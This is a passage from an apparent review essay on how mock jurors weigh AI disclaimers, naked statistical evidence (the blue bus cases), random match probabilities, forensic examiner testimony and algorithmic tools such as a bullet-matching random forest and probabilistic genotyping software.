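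A warning such as "this may be inaccurate" can also raise trust, because readers might conclude that a system that admits its limits is honest and rely on it more. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, calls this the transparency paradox and argues that disclaimers create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions, but the study's evidence for that claim is weak.

Todkar had 52 people rate short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI, which produced 378 sets of ratings. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Half the passages also included persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Participants rated their trust, how likely the information was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, all from 1 to 5.

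Trust averaged 3.94, and the disclaimer's position made no significant difference to its reported influence. Reported influence averaged 3.40 for bold disclaimers and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People evidently reported moderate influence from a disclaimer that didn't exist, so we can't learn much from these ratings about the effect of real ones.

The paradox rests on written comments. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. Some people may well react this way, but a few comments do not establish how often this happens or whether it outweighs the added caution that the disclaimer prompted in others. Overconfidence also means trusting something more than its accuracy warrants, and the study did not measure the accuracy of the passages or whether disclaimers changed how well people judged it. The disclaimer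 in the AI category described the text as "general information about AI systems", which a reader could easily take as a note on the subject matter and never learn that AI had helped write it.

If the effect is real, it probably depends on who makes the disclosure. Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their own use of AI were trusted less, and in court the disclosure usually comes from a person. A chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes may come across as modesty, but an officer who admits using a chatbot may seem lazy.

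### Do jurors treat AI output as fact?

Many court officials believe that jurors will trust AI too much. Runyon's *AI evidence in jury trials* (2025) quotes Jawwaad Johnson, director of the Center for Jury Studies at the National Center for State Courts, who said in a webinar that people often treat AI output as factual and that this "inflates credibility across the board". The National Center's guide for judges, *AI-generated evidence*, warns that AI can "unfairly sway jurors". In England, Chambers's *Artificial intelligence as criminal evidence* tells magistrates (lay judges who hear smaller criminal cases) that people often trust machines too much because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output.

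Johnson introduced the claim with "we know", but Runyon mentions no study supporting it. At the same webinar, Maura Grossman, a lawyer and research professor, warned of the opposite danger, that too much talk of fakes could make jurors cynical about legitimate evidence. Both could be right about different jurors or different evidence, but a court can't guard against both dangers with the same instruction.

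Some of the support comes from interviews with public defenders in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024). Several of them said that judges and jurors did not question forensic software, such as programs that calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. According to the defenders, judges admitted these programs' results because they considered them as reliable as traditional DNA testing, though the two methods differ significantly. Defence lawyers are well placed to notice this problem, but they also have an obvious reason to think that jurors believed the prosecution's evidence too readily. Their account also suggests that judges trusted the software because they associated it with DNA testing, so a label reading "AI" might have reduced that trust.

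*Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* plausibly argues that algorithmic tools may seem more reliable than they are because they appear objective and their workings are secret, so fact-finders miss errors and bias. This is a good reason to let the defence examine the software, but we can't predict from it how jurors will respond to a label, because the appearance of objectivity may come from a precise number, a confident expert or a clean printout.

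High credibility ratings also do not show that disclosing an algorithm raises trust. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), 250 of 259 mock jurors rated an expert who testified about a bullet-matching algorithm as moderately or extremely credible, but 535 of 569 gave the human firearms examiner the same ratings. Because almost all the ratings were near the top of the scale, an algorithm could have raised them only slightly.

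Jurors may also believe AI output because they don't know that it is AI. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, tried to tell authentic material from AI-generated material. They did slightly worse than chance, too readily accepting fake images and audio and dismissing genuine video and text. Participants who mistook a fake photograph for a real one trusted it as a photograph. Their mistake is a reason to want labels, but it isn't evidence that they would have trusted the picture more if they had known AI made it.

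Jurors might respond like the readers of health answers in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, who liked the AI's writing but not the AI label. If so, they might believe an AI-drafted report because it is fluent and well organised, and an accurate label would remove some of that advantage. Lawmakers could then be right to want the label even if Johnson is right about AI output.

None of these studies shows that an AI label by itself makes evidence more authoritative to jurors. Even the "expert" label that Gallegos and colleagues gave their AI did not make it more persuasive. The closest courtroom evidence points to a loss of trust. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, mock jurors became less confident in an expert witness after learning that the expert had used AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT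 to help create his report.

Those examples involve a person whose own judgement the jury expected to hear, and the research on tasks predicts aversion to AI in such cases. A fairer test of the officials' fear would use a measurement or a match. Mock jurors would all see the same fingerprint result, and researchers would vary only whether the report attributed it to "software", "AI software" or a human examiner. Some of the results would have to be wrong, with clues that a careful juror could find. If jurors convicted more often on the faulty matches when the report attributed them to AI, the label would have raised trust where misplaced trust does the most harm.

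## How jurors weigh statistics

Evidence from an AI tool often reaches a jury as a number, such as a match score or the tool's accuracy rate. Long before anyone proposed AI labels, psychologists found that mock jurors react very differently to the same number depending on whether it seems to describe a group or the event in the case. Most of these findings come from studies of American students who read a short invented trial.

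### The blue bus

The psychologist Gary Wells published the best-known case in 1992. A bus runs over Mrs. Prob's dog, but she is colour-blind and cannot tell whose bus it was. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road, and she brings a civil suit against the Blue Bus Company. Jurors should rule for her if they think it more likely than not that a blue bus ran over the dog.

Niedermeier (1999), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making*, describes two of Wells's versions of the blue bus case. In one, an official compares tyre tracks from the scene with all 20 buses, ten from each company, and the tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones. In the other, the official uses a matching technique that is right 80% of the time, and testifies that he believes a blue bus killed the dog. Both groups of participants put the probability that a blue bus killed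 the dog at about 80%, but fewer than 20% of the first group held the blue bus company liable, compared with nearly 70% of the second.

The two pieces of evidence deserve the same weight, since each has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the fleets are the same size. But the first group had only naked statistical evidence, which is a number about a group or class offered alone as proof about one person or event. Researchers call the difference in verdicts the Wells effect.

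In a common model of how jurors decide, they update a probability with each piece of evidence and convict if the final figure passes a threshold. Wells's results are a problem for this model because the two groups had the same probability and the same instructions about the threshold, yet reached different verdicts.

Later researchers mostly found smaller gaps. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé reused the bus story in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999), as did Tripp in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (2010). English, Denison and Friedman shortened it in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (2022) and asked people to predict a judge's decision.

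| | Liable on percentages | Liable on an identification | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, first experiment | 8% | 67% | |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | 25% | 47% | The identification was a partial match to one blue bus |
| Tripp | 24% | 44% | Pools evidence pointing 80% and 40% to the blue company |
| English and colleagues, fourth experiment | 44% | 62% | Predictions about a human judge |

The direction is consistent, but the gap a lawyer sees will probably be smaller than the 59 points Wells originally found. Some participants may also not have understood the legal standard. Tripp gave 152 students a definition of "preponderance of the evidence" and quizzed them on it immediately, and 38 failed.

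### Why the same 80% leads to different verdicts

Wells thought that jurors ask whether the testimony would be wrong if a grey bus had killed the dog, which he called fact-to-evidence reasoning. The statement that the tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones would still be true, but the official's belief that a blue bus did it would be false. So a juror can clear the Blue Bus Company without rejecting the statement about the tracks, but must conclude that the official who blamed a blue bus was mistaken.

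According to Tripp, Niedermeier and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that people like to rely on another person's judgement. They had a computer program draw the conclusion about the bus, and participants accepted it as readily as a human witness's. They also found no significant difference between testimony that stated a conclusion and testimony that did not. This second result is a problem for Wells's theory, because a witness who states no conclusion has said nothing that would be false if a grey bus were responsible.

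Niedermeier and colleagues found the most consistent support for a third idea, ease of simulation. Jurors are reluctant to find a defendant liable when they can easily imagine events in which the defendant is innocent, as they can when two grey buses have matching tyres. In the partial-match version, the tracks partly matched one blue bus and one grey bus, and the test gave an 80% chance that the blue bus was responsible. Participants found it harder to imagine that the grey bus was responsible, and they held the company liable almost twice as often.

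In another of their experiments, the defence lawyer suggested that a second bus might have driven over the tracks and left its own. The official agreed that this was possible but had seen no sign of it. Participants became much less willing to hold the company liable, although their probability estimates did not change.

Niedermeier then ran four more experiments with 360 students, with mixed results. In every experiment, students who found it easier to imagine another culprit were less willing to hold the blue company liable, with a combined correlation of 0.35. But they rated how easy this was after giving a verdict, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Niedermeier thought this implausible.

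Attempts to change verdicts by changing how easily students could imagine another culprit mostly failed. In one version of the story, 95 of the 100 taxis that matched the tracks were blue, and the other five belonged either to one rival company or to five. Students rated another culprit easier to imagine when there were five rivals, but they held the blue company liable about as often. Niedermeier thought the wording of the question might explain the difference in ratings, but the experiment is still evidence against the idea that verdicts depend on how easily jurors can imagine another culprit.

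Only about 30% of the students in the taxi experiment held the company liable, although the evidence made it 95% likely that the company was responsible. This suggests a higher probability doesn't overcome jurors' reluctance to find liability from statistics alone, though Niedermeier didn't test identification evidence at 95% for comparison.

Niedermeier's follow-ups also compared the two kinds of match in a flawed way. The official concluded that a blue bus killed the dog in the partial-match version but drew no conclusion in the complete-match version. The students may have been responding to his opinion and not to how easily they could picture a grey bus. The earlier finding that a stated conclusion makes no difference reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

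Carelessness is a less likely explanation. In the last experiment, Niedermeier told half the students that they would have to defend their verdicts in front of the group. Among those students, 14% held the company liable on the complete match and 60% on the partial match. That gap was at least as large as the one among the other students. Each percentage is based on only about 15 students, so the figures are rough.

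*Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes, 2012) provides the clearest evidence that probability is only one input to a verdict. Adding a witness whose testimony gave no information about which company was responsible changed mock jurors' verdicts but not their probability estimates. When the researchers instead changed how strongly the evidence pointed to one company, both the estimates and the verdicts changed, and the change in estimates helped explain the change in verdicts.

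Philosophers have proposed that statistical evidence lacks a causal tie to the defendant's act. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) explains Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, in which the act causes individualised evidence but not statistical evidence. For example, a robber's DNA is on the knife because he held it, but a company's share of the buses would be the same no matter whose bus hit the dog.

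Chiao objects that statistics often depend on what the defendant did. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and one of the 99 is on trial. If he had not joined the attack, the number of attackers would have been 98.

The causal account also fits the bus experiments badly. Participants discounted the tyre tracks even though the bus that killed the dog had made them. In another of Wells's versions, an attendant at a weigh station wrote "blue bus" in a logbook ten minutes before the accident. The accident cannot have caused that entry, but participants gave it far more weight than the tracks. A looser causal account, in which the evidence must come from contact with one particular bus, could explain the logbook result. It does not explain why participants discounted the tracks, unless jurors forget the tracks and think only about the fleet.

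Ease of simulation is therefore the best-supported explanation, though it is probably incomplete. The preference for a human's word did worst in these experiments. None of them directly tested Thomson's account, which is mainly about what courts should accept.

Jurors may not be wrong to hesitate over statistical evidence alone. Tripp calls this hesitation, the Wells effect, a grave error in judgement, and under the civil standard an 80% probability should be enough. But if running 80% of the buses were enough to make the Blue Bus Company liable, it would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus and its rival would pay for none, although the rival caused a fifth of them. Courts have also almost always rejected naked statistical evidence, according to *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987).

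### Mistaking a rare match for proof of guilt

Jurors can also give a number too much weight. A random match probability is the chance that a person picked at random would match a trace from the crime scene. People sometimes read it as the probability that the defendant is innocent. Thompson and Schumann named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. They heard it from an experienced prosecutor, who reasoned that if 10% of people share the culprit's blood type, a suspect who has it is 90% likely to be guilty.

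Suppose the other evidence makes a suspect 20% likely to be guilty, and his blood then matches a type shared by 10% of people. Among 100 such suspects, all 20 guilty ones would match, and 8 of the 80 innocent ones would match by coincidence. So 20 of the 28 matching suspects would be guilty, which makes the probability of guilt 71%, not 90%.

The mistake is worse when the other evidence is weaker. If the suspect had been only 1% likely to be guilty before the match, the match would raise the figure to about 9%, but the prosecutor's method would still give 90%. This matters for any suspect the police found by searching a database, since there may be little other evidence against them.

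Thompson and Schumann also describe the defence attorney's fallacy, in which a lawyer dismisses a match as irrelevant because many other people would also match. In a city of a million, a match on a blood type shared by 1% of people leaves 10,000 residents but rules out the other 990,000.

In one experiment, 144 students read about a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched one from the robber's ski mask. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people had such hair, about 20,000 in a city of a million. The two statements describe the same evidence, but 22.2% of the first group put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, against 4.2% of the second. The average estimate was 72% in the first group and 53% in the second.

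The wording that produced more fallacies also produced the more accurate average estimate. Based on students' beliefs before the hair evidence, the correct estimate averaged 93%, so both groups gave the match too little weight. In a second experiment, 73 students read both fallacious arguments, and 68.5% called the defence's argument correct, while 28.8% called the prosecution's correct. Counting how many people commit the prosecutor's fallacy can therefore be misleading, because most of these students erred in the opposite direction.

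### How the presentation changes verdicts

Thompson and Schumann asked only for probabilities, but Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, also asked for verdicts. They gave 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany two realistic rape case files. In each, a DNA expert testified that the profile occurred in one person in a million and reported how often laboratories wrongly declare a match. One file gave these figures as probabilities, such as 0.0001%, and the other as natural frequencies, which are simple counts from one population, such as 1 in 1,000,000.

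Participants returned 50% to 100% more guilty verdicts, depending on the condition, when they read probabilities than when they read natural frequencies. They also understood the evidence far less well. With natural frequencies, about 40% to 50% of the students and 70% to 75% of the jurists worked out the correct probability that the defendant had the profile or was the source of the DNA. With probabilities, only one student and a few jurists did. Many of the others subtracted one of the figures from 100%, as the prosecutor had done.

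The format mattered more than whether a victim had identified the defendant. Jurors convicted slightly more often when the victim had identified him before the DNA test than when the police found him through a DNA database, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Counts may also work by making jurors think of other people. Lindsey and colleagues describe studies in which Jonathan Koehler told mock jurors either that the suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching if he were not the source, or that one in a thousand people in Houston would also match. Most of those who read the percentage were 99% certain that the suspect was the source, while more than a third of those who read the count were 99% certain that he was not. Like the two grey buses, the people in Houston are other possible culprits whom a juror can picture.

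Changing only the notation may do little. Goodman (1986), in *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, gave 223 jurors a figure as either "1 in 1000" or ".1%", and their verdicts did not differ significantly. Although "1 in 1000" is written as a count, it does not locate the other matching people in a particular place such as Houston. Lindsey and colleagues also converted the laboratory's error figures into counts, so participants could combine all the numbers with little arithmetic.

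### What people expect of a computer judge

People who think a computer reasons only with numbers might expect it to treat bus percentages and a witness's testimony alike. English and colleagues tested this in six online experiments, in which 2,664 Americans predicted what a human judge and an "autonomous computer system" would decide.

The first four experiments used the story of the dog, with cartoon-like pictures of the judges. The evidence put the probability that the blue company was responsible at 85% in the first two, 98% in the third and 80% in the fourth. Participants answered on seven-point scales in the first three and yes or no in the fourth. In all four, they thought the computer was more likely than the human to rule against the company. But they also expected both judges to prefer the witness to the percentages, so the prediction failed.

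The fifth experiment had no pictures, and its 707 participants read about a taxi that had either injured a woman or rushed an injured woman to hospital. This time, participants expected the human judge to be more willing to act on the witness's account than on the percentages, by 0.53 points on the seven-point scale. The difference for the computer was not significant. Participants also expected the computer to be more willing than the human to punish or reward the taxi company, and this difference was larger for punishment.

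English and colleagues ran a sixth experiment with 935 people to find out what had changed, and varied the pictures directly. The table shows, in points on the seven-point scale, how much more likely participants thought a judge was to punish the company based on a witness's word than on percentages.

| | With cartoon images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Computer judge | 0.47 | 0.05 |

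Whether the taxi killed a dog or injured a woman made no difference. English and colleagues suspect that the cartoons made the story seem fictional, and that in fiction a computer can think like a person, but they did not test this. Researchers who design mock trials about AI still have reason to be careful with illustrations, which may change what participants think the machine is.

These predictions about a judge suggest that many people think a computer cannot distinguish a fact about a fleet from a fact about one bus. A juror who believes this may doubt that a computer's identification is about the defendant in particular. The predictions are not verdicts, so they do not show how much weight jurors give a computer's output.

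### The same AI output in two wordings

Suppose a program that monitors street microphones classifies a sound as a gunshot. An expert could testify that 80% of sounds with this acoustic pattern are gunshots, or that the program identified the sound as a gunshot and such identifications are right 80% of the time. Both statements can describe the same test results. The bus experiments suggest that jurors would discount the first, which reads as a statistic about a group, and more readily accept the second.

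None of these researchers varied the wording of an AI output, so this is an inference. The closest test comes from Niedermeier and colleagues, who replaced the witness with a computer program. Its conclusion persuaded participants as well as a human's did, which suggests that jurors do not discount a finding just because a machine produced it. But the program's conclusion was about one bus, and participants in the 1990s may have seen it quite differently from how jurors now see AI.

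If the inference is right, an honest explanation of an AI system could lead jurors to trust its output less and give it less weight, even if the explanation reveals no fault. Chiao points out that machine-learning systems assess a case by comparing it with many similar ones, and traces unease about algorithms in court to the feeling that what is true of many people like you may not be true of you. Jurors who hear an expert explain this may come to see an identification as a group statistic.

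Lawyers can present the same error rate in ways that favour either side. If a face-recognition program wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, a prosecutor can say that there was only a 0.1% chance of a match if the defendant was innocent. The defence can reply that the program would match about 1,000 innocent people in a city of a million. Both statements are accurate, so neither lawyer has obvious grounds to object to the other's, but Koehler's results suggest that the choice between them could decide the verdict.

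## How jurors weigh forensic evidence and forensic algorithms

Jurors usually hear a forensic result from an examiner, who compares a mark from the crime scene with one from the suspect, decides largely by eye, and testifies that they match. Increasingly, software produces a score or a list of candidates before the examiner looks. Jurors can't repeat the comparison, so they have to decide how far to trust the examiner, the method and sometimes the program. Most experiments on how they do this used mock jurors and human examiners, and few showed the jurors an algorithm's output.

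### Experience counts for more than testing

*Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), by Jonathan Koehler, Michael Saks, N.J. Schweitzer and Dawn McQuiston, reports two experiments that varied whether anyone had scientifically tested the method behind a forensic match, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was.

In the online experiment, each participant read a summary of about 700 words describing either a sexual assault with bite-mark evidence or an attempted murder with fingerprint evidence. Participants thought a tested method gave stronger evidence of identity, but testing did not affect their judgements of guilt. The examiner's experience affected both. In every version, most participants voted to acquit.

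The researchers then filmed eight versions of the fingerprint case as a trial and showed them to real jurors and other adults eligible for jury service, who deliberated in groups. Participants again gave more weight to the experienced examiner's evidence. Whether anyone had tested the method no longer made a difference, and sophisticated technology had no effect in either experiment.

The researchers think jurors use experience as a stand-in for the quality of evidence they can't assess themselves, but Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* quotes the researchers as saying that experience and credentials predict accuracy poorly. The experienced examiner differed from the novice in several ways, including training, casework and court appearances, so the experiments don't show which of these impressed jurors.

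The effect on verdicts is less certain. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018), a summary for the US National Institute of Justice, describes what appears to be the same video experiment and reports that the examiner's experience did not seem to change the verdict.

Questions from real jurors suggest more interest in substance than in credentials. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of research on juries and scientific evidence, describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may ask witnesses questions. Jurors in those trials asked experts 257 questions. A third were about causation, and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience.

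These findings are compatible. A juror may ask about causation and still rely on the expert's career if the answer makes no sense. The Arizona jurors were also deciding civil cases, where both sides often call experts. In a criminal trial with one fingerprint examiner, jurors may have little besides the examiner's career to go on.

These experiments found no effect of technology, which is a reason to doubt that jurors will be impressed by an AI tool simply because it is advanced. They did find an effect of experience, which suggests a different risk, although none of them tested it with AI. Jurors may judge a program's output by the experience of the person who presents it, and so might give more weight to an untested program presented by a veteran than to a validated one presented by a novice.

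### Does the wording of a match matter?

Forensic examiners describe the same finding in many ways. *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) gave 1,252 online participants a short account of a masked robber at a convenience store. Some read only that the police had arrested someone nearby. The others also read one of 15 statements by a fingerprint examiner, mostly drawn from real trials and professional guidelines. The table shows the average answers for some of these groups.

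| What the examiner said | Defendant is the robber (1 to 7) | Chance he left the print |
|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 3.16 | |
| The prints matched | 4.54 | 64% |
| Same source, and the chance of two people sharing a print is 1 in 10 to the 86th power | 4.57 | 67% |
| Matched, but the print could have come from someone else | 3.50 | 49% |
| The defendant cannot be excluded | 3.56 | 50% |
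| The comparison was inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| The defendant was excluded | 3.06 | 42% |

The extravagant claim about 10 to the 86th power, which a former FBI supervisor made in a real hearing, added almost nothing to a plain statement that the prints matched. One reason may be that about 93% of participants already believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique. Even if they are, an examiner can confuse two similar prints, because the mark at a crime scene is often partial or smudged.

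Participants who read a concession that the print could have come from someone else were not significantly more inclined to think the defendant was the robber than those who read about no fingerprint evidence. That is an overreaction, because any match could in principle be mistaken, yet most still have some value as evidence. In a second experiment, admitting the possibility of error weakened the evidence whether the admission came during direct examination or cross-examination, but explaining the examiner's method reduced this effect.

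In the last row of the table, participants who read that the examiner had excluded the defendant still gave a 42% chance that he had left the print. Garrett and Mitchell suspect that people assumed the prosecution had some reason to charge him. The participants, who earned 25 or 50 cents, may also have read carelessly.

Judges have begun to limit what firearms examiners may claim. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a trial judge who would allow an expert to say, at most, that the recovered gun "cannot be excluded" as the source of a cartridge casing. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier had tested this wording in 2020. According to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, 1,420 participants in their first experiment read one of seven conclusions. Participants convicted more often when the examiner declared a match, whether the examiner called it an identification or claimed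 "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". The only limit on wording that affected verdicts was "cannot be excluded". In a second experiment with 1,260 people, cross-examination did not consistently lead participants to discount the examiner's conclusion.

Another judicial limit lets the examiner say only that the marks are "consistent with" the gun. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) call this limit ineffective in the title of their paper, *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*.

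Official guidelines on wording may not help jurors much either. Samantha Springer, a research assistant at CSAFE, describes an experiment by Cassidy Koolmees and colleagues based on the US Justice Department's 2018 guidelines for forensic testimony. Participants listened to a mock trial in which the expert broke the guidelines between zero and five times. The violations did not significantly affect how credible participants found the expert or how strong they found the evidence. Verdicts differed only between testimony with no violations and testimony with four or five. *Improving Juror Comprehension of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (Goldfarb, Lothridge and colleagues, 2025) describes a video that researchers at the same university later made to teach jurors the guidelines.

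Replacing words with numbers brings other problems. FRStat, a fingerprint comparison program, reports a likelihood ratio. In a 2018 experiment by Garrett and colleagues, mock jurors gave much the same probability that the defendant was the source of the prints whether the ratio was 10 or 100,000. With even prior odds, those ratios imply probabilities of about 91% and 99.999%.

Translating a number into words can even reverse its effect. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, published by the US National Association of Science Writers, describes research by Kristy Martire and colleagues. Mock jurors who saw a likelihood ratio of 4.5 became slightly more confident that the defendant was guilty, as they should. Those who read the official verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" evidence, became less confident. They apparently took weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence, perhaps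 because they expected the prosecution to have stronger evidence.

Jurors therefore pay attention to whether the examiner declares a match and whether the examiner admits doubt, but pay little attention to degrees of certainty in between. That would make it hard for an AI label to communicate degrees of reliability. Jurors may give full weight to a label they read as a declared match and almost none to one they read as an admission of doubt.

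### Why the error rate caps the value of a match

A random match probability covers only the chance that two samples match by coincidence. It doesn't include the chance that the laboratory reports a match when the samples differ, for example because somebody mixed up two tubes, and that chance can be much larger.

Suppose that one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, and the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between samples that don't match. Suppose also that it always reports a true match. If the defendant is not the source, the chance of a reported match is

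0.000001 + (0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001001

The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.001001, or about 999. A reported match is therefore about a thousand times as likely if the defendant is the source as if someone else is, although the expert may have testified to a figure of one in a million.

| Chance of a coincidental match | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
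| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 9,901 |
| 1 in 1 million | Zero | 1,000,000 |

Cutting the laboratory's false positive rate to a tenth makes a DNA match ten times as strong, while making the profile rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, adds almost nothing.

The cap matters most when there is little other evidence. If the police found the defendant by searching a database, a juror might reasonably start with odds of 1 to 10,000 that he is the source. A likelihood ratio of a million would raise the probability to 99%, but a ratio of 999 would raise it to only 9%. If the other evidence had already put the probability at 50%, either ratio would raise it to at least 99.9%.

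The relevant error rate is the one for samples like those in the case, and it can be hard to find. A laboratory may have tested its examiners on clean samples and then had them analyze degraded ones. People may also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns, wrongly declare 10 matches and call 500 comparisons inconclusive. The false-positive rate is 1% if the inconclusive comparisons are included and 2% if they are left out.

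Jurors who hear only "one in a million" can't apply the cap, and those who hear about errors don't respond consistently. Martin and Moore describe an experiment by Schweitzer in which an expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. The concession weakened bite-mark evidence but made fingerprint evidence more credible. Schweitzer suggested that this was because jurors already trusted fingerprints more. But Garrett and Mitchell found that such admissions weaken fingerprint evidence. Their participants read about the case online, while Schweitzer's watched a video and deliberated. In an earlier study of shoeprints, Koehler found that experts were less persuasive if they conceded a risk of error when questioned by their own side, but that raising the risk in cross-examination had no effect.

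### Defence experts and deliberation

The adversarial system relies on the other side to expose weak science. Opposing experts reduce the weight jurors give forensic evidence, but they don't always help jurors tell good science from bad. Hans describes an experiment in which Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera varied the quality of one expert's research and whether an opposing expert criticised it. The critic produced blanket scepticism, meaning that mock jurors trusted the expert less whether the research was good or bad, and became no better at telling the two apart.

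What the defence expert says also matters. In an experiment by Mitchell and Garrett, an expert who said the fingerprint was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant, neutralised the prosecution's evidence. An expert who discussed the method and its substantial error rates was less effective. Criticising the method may work better against firearms evidence. In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, most participants convicted on a firearms examiner's unchallenged testimony, but significantly fewer did so when the defence called an expert. Hans reports that even a witness who only described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the examiner's impact.

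Deliberation can help jurors understand the evidence. Hans and colleagues tested mock jurors on mitochondrial DNA evidence before and after they deliberated, and those with less formal education gained the most. Jurors who worried about the dangers of science understood the evidence less well, while enthusiasm for science made no difference. If attitudes to AI work the same way, jurors who fear it may misread AI labels the most.

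Better understanding may not change the weight jurors give the evidence. In the video experiment by Koehler and colleagues, deliberation had little effect on ratings of the evidence, and jurors still preferred the experienced examiner. But deliberation changed the verdicts of nearly one juror in five, almost always from guilty to not guilty.

Hans is fairly optimistic about juries overall. In a classic study, American judges agreed with the jury's verdict in 78% of criminal trials, and later research found that disagreement was no more common in complex trials. Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials and judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. But agreement with a judge is weak evidence that a jury understood the science, because the judge may not have understood it either. Hans cites a study in which only 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology.

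### A bullet-matching algorithm in front of mock jurors

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and VanderPlas tested how potential jurors respond when an algorithm supports a human examiner. The ridges inside a gun barrel scratch a bullet as it passes through. The algorithm extracts a profile of each scratched strip from three-dimensional scans of two bullets and compares the profiles. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, scores each pair of strips from 0 to 1. The algorithm then averages the scores for the best alignment into one score for the two bullets.

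The 569 participants read testimony from the trial of Richard Cole for an attempted robbery. The only evidence against him was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in his car. Rogers and VanderPlas varied three things, which made 12 versions:

- The examiner declared a match, eliminated the gun, or called the comparison inconclusive.
- The testimony either included the algorithm or did not.
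- It either included pictures, such as photographs of a rifled barrel and charts of the scores, or did not.

When the algorithm was used, the examiner also reported its score, which was 0.989 for the match, 0.34 for the inconclusive result and 0.034 for the elimination. A second witness, who had helped develop the algorithm, explained how it worked and what its limitations were.

Participants rated almost everything highly. Across all versions, 508 of 569 put the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories, and nearly as many did the same for how scientific it was. Because the ratings were bunched so tightly at the top, the researchers could not find a difference between testimony with and without the algorithm, or with and without pictures.

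The examiner's conclusion did affect verdicts. When the examiner declared a match, 62% of participants convicted, compared with 7% for an inconclusive result and 5% for an elimination. On average, those who acquitted despite a match gave a 76% probability that Cole's gun had fired the shot, but a 60% probability that he had committed the crime.

The value of a score of 0.989 as evidence depends on how often bullets from different guns score that high, so it can't be read as a 98.9% chance that the bullet came from the gun. Rogers and VanderPlas checked whether participants had copied the score as their probability and found no sign of it. Participants did find the algorithm harder to follow, however. By the paper's counts, 81% of those who read about both methods gave their understanding of the examiner's comparison one of the top two ratings, compared with 61% for the algorithm. These ratings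 reflect how well participants thought they understood, which may differ from how well they actually understood.

These ratings are so high that an algorithm could hardly raise them, so they can't show whether jurors defer to one. They also can't show that jurors treat an algorithm like a human examiner, because the top of the scale could hide a real difference.

A better scale would not fully solve the problem, because the algorithm's scores always fitted the examiner's conclusion. Jurors would show deference if they followed the algorithm when it conflicted with the examiner. They would show discounting if they gave an algorithm's result, presented without an examiner's conclusion, less weight than the conclusion of an equally accurate examiner. For the same reason, the experiment could not measure whether jurors notice a faulty output.

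Rogers and VanderPlas suggest adding stronger cross-examination about error rates and wrongful convictions so that ratings can vary more. They also began a follow-up study to compare ways of asking the question, such as probabilities, bets and opinions of guilt. Choosing a better scale should help a later experiment detect an effect, but it does not test deference.

### Software treated as ordinary DNA evidence

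Public defenders believe they have seen deference in real courtrooms, but this evidence comes from interviews with one side. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people, none of them judges or jurors, between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders, and the others were technologists, a scientist and a legal expert who worked with them.

Much of the discussion concerned probabilistic genotyping, software that interprets DNA mixtures too complicated to read by hand. An analyst enters the crime-scene sample, the defendant's profile, an estimate of how many people contributed, and two competing hypotheses. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio. Traditional DNA analysis of a clean sample from one person is widely accepted as reliable, but the software's reliability on complex mixtures is still much debated.

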